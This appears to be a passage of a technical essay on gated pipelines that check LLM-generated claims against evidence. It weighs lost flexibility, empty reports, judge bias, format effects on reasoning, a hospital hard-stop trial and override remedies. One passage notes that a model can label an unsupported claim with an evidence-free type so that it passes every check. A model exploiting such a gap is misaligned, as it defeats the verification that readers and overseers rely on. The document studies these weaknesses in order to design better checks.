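Stable errors also affect how a team should choose its test reports. The 20 brain reports for each method came from only two groups of participants. If the stored claim about one group were wrong, all ten claim-locked reports on that group would repeat the error, and reading more than one would reveal nothing new about accuracy. To estimate how often its reports are wrong, a team needs to sample many evidence records, but it can read just one report on each.

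## What users lose in flexibility and how to give some back

A pipeline can have a low residual error and still disappoint its users, because a gate also stops useful content that its designer didn't plan for. Users lose some freedom to choose content and wording, draw new conclusions, make late edits and move to a new subject.

Gupta's pipeline permits six types of claim, such as comparisons and fee justifications. A user who asks which card has the best customer service should get no answer, since none of the types covers service and the evidence contains nothing about it. The user also can't find out how much us-bank-altitude-go would earn over five years, because the gate rejects any number that isn't on its list, even the result of one multiplication, $5 \times 1{,}031 = 5{,}155$.

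A short list of types can also backfire. Two of the six types don't require any particular evidence. If the model labels a remark about customer service as one of these and leaves the other fields of the claim record empty, the remark passes every check.

These pipelines also restrict wording. The model can't write that the card earns "about $1,000", because the prompt forbids rounding and the gate checks for exact figures. Claim-locked reporting never raises a claim's permitted strength, so a neuroscientist who knows of three other studies with the same result can't state it more firmly until someone adds those studies to the evidence record.

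New conclusions are harder to allow, because a good one may not appear in any source. Suppose the evidence on the tutoring programme includes a list of schools that offered tutoring and a list of schools that a strike closed for two weeks. An analyst comparing the lists notices that the strike closed only schools without tutoring, which could explain the one-point difference in scores. That conclusion appears in neither list, so a gate that requires a single supporting passage will reject it.

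Late edits become slow because every change, even from "pupils" to "students", has to go back through the gate. If a programme's director says on the evening before publication that the programme cost $320 per pupil, not $300, the editor has to correct the evidence record and wait for a new decision on every claim that uses the cost.

A gated pipeline needs new rules for each new subject. Gupta sketches how his approach might carry over to medical decisions and loan risk, but his rules on evidence types apply only to credit cards, the only subject he tested. A hospital would have to decide, for instance, whether a claim about side effects may cite a drug's label or needs trial data. Claim-locked reporting used the fewest tokens of the methods its developers measured, but it needs similar preparation.

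### Empty reports and a preference for unchecked text

Some of Gupta's reports ended up empty. After one repair pass, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations (37 of 150) had no verified claims left, compared with 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's (2 of 150). About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's users would have received nothing, even though its average of 1.74 verified claims would seem enough for a short but usable text. Limiting the evidence can have a similar effect. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, many supported claims failed because the models had only one tool's output.

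Gupta suggests a minimum number of claims, a fixed template as a fallback, or a stronger model. The minimum only detects the problem. The template is the safest of the three and creates no way around the checks. A stronger model costs more. Gupta estimates that an explanation from Sonnet costs about $0.05, some 50 times as much as one from GPT-4o-mini.

He also tested whether checked text was less useful. GPT-4o judged 150 comparisons between a model's claims that had passed the gate and an unfiltered explanation that the same model had written from a brief summary. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 0 means the judge always prefers the unfiltered text, the gated text scored 0.30 for Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 for Llama.

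However, the judge strongly favoured whichever text came first. Gupta showed it each pair in both orders, and it chose the first text in 83% of the 300 calls. Its verdict changed with the order in 99 of the 150 pairs, and together these totals imply that it picked the first text both times in all 99. The order made no difference in the other 51 pairs, and the average scores imply that the judge chose the unfiltered text in 44 of them.

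A result of 44 to 7 is still lopsided, but it only concerns how the texts read. The judge saw the user's goal and the names of the cards, not the evidence, so it couldn't tell a correct fee from an invented one. Even in Sonnet's unfiltered text, the gate rejected more than half of the claims. Sonnet's gated text kept the most claims but scored lowest, so missing content probably doesn't explain the whole preference. The gated texts may be dull to read because the model wrote each claim separately to pass a check, and code then joined them. Users who can't see the evidence might well make the same choice as the judge.

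People may react differently from a model, and HAIMEDA's 30% time saving came from a single expert. A better test could follow the design of *A randomized-controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use* (Myers, Gojraty and colleagues, 2010), which randomly assigned 59 physicians to three versions of a program for writing patient notes. One version forced them to correct unapproved drug abbreviations, another corrected the abbreviations automatically, and the third gave no alerts. Researchers could randomly assign authors to a blocking gate, automatic downgrades or no gate, and count the supported claims that each group delivered.

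### Strict formats and reasoning

A gated pipeline usually needs claim records in JSON or a similar format. Developers can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next token that would break the format. If either method makes the model reason worse, the claims will be weaker before they reach the gate.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute about this by reporting that strict formats lowered several models' scores on reasoning tasks but often raised them on classification, where a format can rule out invalid answers. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% in JSON of its own design and 49% when it had to follow a *schema*, a fixed list of fields. The order of the fields can also matter. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before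 its reasoning in JSON mode, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When he gave Llama 3 8B clear instructions, structured output did slightly better than unstructured output on all three tasks. On the letter puzzle, the same JSON prompt scored 77% with the format enforced and 73% without, while plain text scored about 66%. Kurt's company sells software for structured output, but his criticism of that prompt is fair.

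There is also a mathematical reason why enforcing a format can help, which Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and would now write the correct answer in the required format with probability $P$. Constrained decoding removes the invalid continuations and rescales the others, so the probability becomes

$$\frac{P}{Z}, \qquad 0 < Z \leq 1,$$

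where $Z$ measures how much probability the valid tokens had at each step. In a one-step answer with $P = 60\%$ and a 10% chance of breaking the format, the probability of a correct answer rises to $0.6/0.9 \approx 67\%$. In tests with eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding as long as the prompt and the expected format stayed the same.

The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, which isn't always true in a gated pipeline. If the right claim belongs to a type the schema lacks, its probability falls to zero and the model has to write something else. The proof also takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a format that disrupts the reasoning.

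Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found signs of such disruption. Each of six models that anyone can download lost accuracy on average. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. A model judge also scored the writing quality of five models 4.8 to 15.7 points lower out of 100 when they had to write in LaTeX, a document format. Removing the formatting before judging barely changed the scores, so the prose itself was probably worse.

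Task difficulty also matters, according to Hengxin Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with JSON, largely because its answers reached the length limit. Even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, though the difference was only 7 answers out of 133.

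Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Haiku 4.5. This may be because their schema required only reasoning and an answer, while Hengxin Fan's also required the known values, the approach and a check of each step. His results for GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard maths problems show how much the form of the request can matter.

| How the model had to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free text | 60% |
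| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| JSON with many required fields | 34% |
| A function call only | 10% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The result in the last row is a serious concern because programs often collect structured data from a model through function calls, and GPT-4o-mini left out its reasoning when it had to respond with only a function call.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) contradicts Lee and colleagues on the cause. In its tests of three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while constrained decoding lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The effect seems to vary so much between models that a team needs to test its own model with and without constrained decoding.

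Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text before it fills in the format. When Lee and colleagues used a second call just for formatting, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do both steps in one call and switch on the format when the model writes a trigger. A gated pipeline can use either method safely if the free text never reaches the reader, though the model may still lose or change a claim when it turns that text into records. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can put a wrong answer in a valid schema, so the gate still has to check the content.

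### A hard stop in medicine

Hospitals have longer experience with software that blocks decisions. In 2006 and 2007, Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such software with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The software checked for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make patients on warfarin bleed. In the control group, a pharmacist raised the problem as usual. In the other group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician took extra steps to override it, usually calling the pharmacy.

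The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. Penn Medicine reports 342 alerts in the trial. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of the alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the control group. But after six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had received treatment late.

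The 57.2% measures only compliance, so it counts an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed both drugs. A gate's rejection rate has the same weakness, because it counts good claims the gate refused along with errors it stopped. The trial also shows that letting people override a block doesn't remove its drawbacks if the override takes a phone call.

It is less clear how much harm the delays did. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and classed the consequences of this trial as not detrimental. It describes delays in giving the antibiotic and cases in which clinicians stopped warfarin by accident. Most reports are less urgent than a patient's treatment, but a warning about a disease outbreak may not be.

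Alerts that require no response may also improve prescribing. In the same review, 58 of the 69 studies found better prescribing, including all four that tested such alerts. This is weak evidence, because none of those four was randomised and most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, note that too many alerts could lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones.

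### Remedies and their risks

Designers can relax a gate in several ways, but each one creates a new bypass or more work.

| Remedy | What users get back | New bypass or workload |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled section for hypotheses | New conclusions and tentative claims | Rejected claims collect there, and readers quote them as findings |
| Warnings for minor failures | Useful claims with small faults | A serious fault that the rules class as minor gets through |
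| Logged overrides | Urgent edits and claims the rules didn't foresee | Editors override out of habit when a deadline is near |
| Human review | Judgments that no rule covers | A queue forms, and reviewers approve claims without reading them |
| Measuring before blocking | An early start in a new subject | All errors get through in the meantime |

The analyst's idea about the strike belongs in a section for hypotheses. Its claim record should cite both lists of schools, and the gate should confirm that the strike closed only schools without tutoring. After that check, only the explanation for the scores is still a hypothesis. The pipeline should keep hypotheses out of the summary. It also shouldn't move rejected claims into the hypotheses section automatically, since that would let them bypass the gate.

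HAIMEDA already warns about smaller omissions. Sigloch and Benzmüller describe a rule that counts the conditions that differ from what the system expects and can warn the expert when the count exceeds a limit. A count works well for many small omissions, but a single wrong unit can ruin a report, so a designer should also sort failures by the harm they could do. When a rule flags something that is never a real error, such as 6000.0 in place of 6000.00, correcting the rule is better than adding another warning.

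An override needs its own log entry with the editor's name, the reason and the exact wording it covers, because without that record it simply bypasses the gate. The override should lapse if the wording or the evidence changes. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar rule for actions by AI agents, requiring the system to check the current facts again before it acts on a person's approval. They have not tested that step. The report should also show that a person accepted the claim after the gate refused it. If editors keep overriding the same rule and a second person agrees with them, the rule is probably wrong.

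Human review can take hours each day. Suppose an organisation produces 20 reports a day with 30 claims each, and the gate refers 15% of the claims to a reviewer. At two minutes per claim, those 90 claims take three hours. If the gate refers 40%, they take eight. A reviewer who has only one hour will be tempted to approve claims unread, so the pipeline should withhold claims that are still waiting for review. Zhu and Wang also consider attackers who deliberately flood the review queue.

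Consiliences' *Verifiable, Not Eliminated* recommends measuring first and blocking later, but gives no results so far. Its checker labels unsupported names and numbers in research digests, but won't block any until there is enough data to set thresholds. For a new subject, a team could start with checks that need little adaptation, such as looking up identifiers and comparing numbers, then write rules about evidence types as it sees which errors occur. Until blocking begins, readers have only the labels to protect them. The team should set an end date for this label-only period, or test the new rules on old drafts, where mistakes do no harm.

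### How strict to be

The right strictness depends partly on how often a check's rejections are correct. Let $q$ be the share of rejected claims that are really unsupported, $C_e$ the cost of releasing an unsupported claim and $C_r$ the cost of losing a supported one, including any harm from delay. Compared with letting the claims through, blocking them is worthwhile if

$$q\,C_e > (1-q)\,C_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{C_e}{C_r} > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

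Only 2 of the 518 flags from Nguyen and Tran's advisory checker were right. Blocking on those flags would make sense only if missing an error did more than 258 times as much harm as wrongly blocking an item. In the study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, about 40% of the failed claims overlapped with a fault that people had marked, so missing an error would need to do only 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a claim.

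Rejections are usually more reliable when the evidence is structured, because code can compare a claim with a stored value. The choice therefore depends on whether the evidence is structured and how much harm errors would cause.

| | Mostly structured evidence | Mostly prose |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost a lot | Block failed claims and let code print the numbers | Block invented sources and have a person approve the main findings |
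| Errors cost little | Block wrong numbers and sources, and warn about other faults | Block invented sources, label doubtful claims and check samples |

A block that nobody can override should be rare. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom says hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In a report, a reference to a source that doesn't exist is comparable, since there is no good reason to print it.

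Different claims in the same report can need different settings. The tutoring report should never print a cost that differs from the accounts, but it can mention the strike as a possible explanation for the scores.
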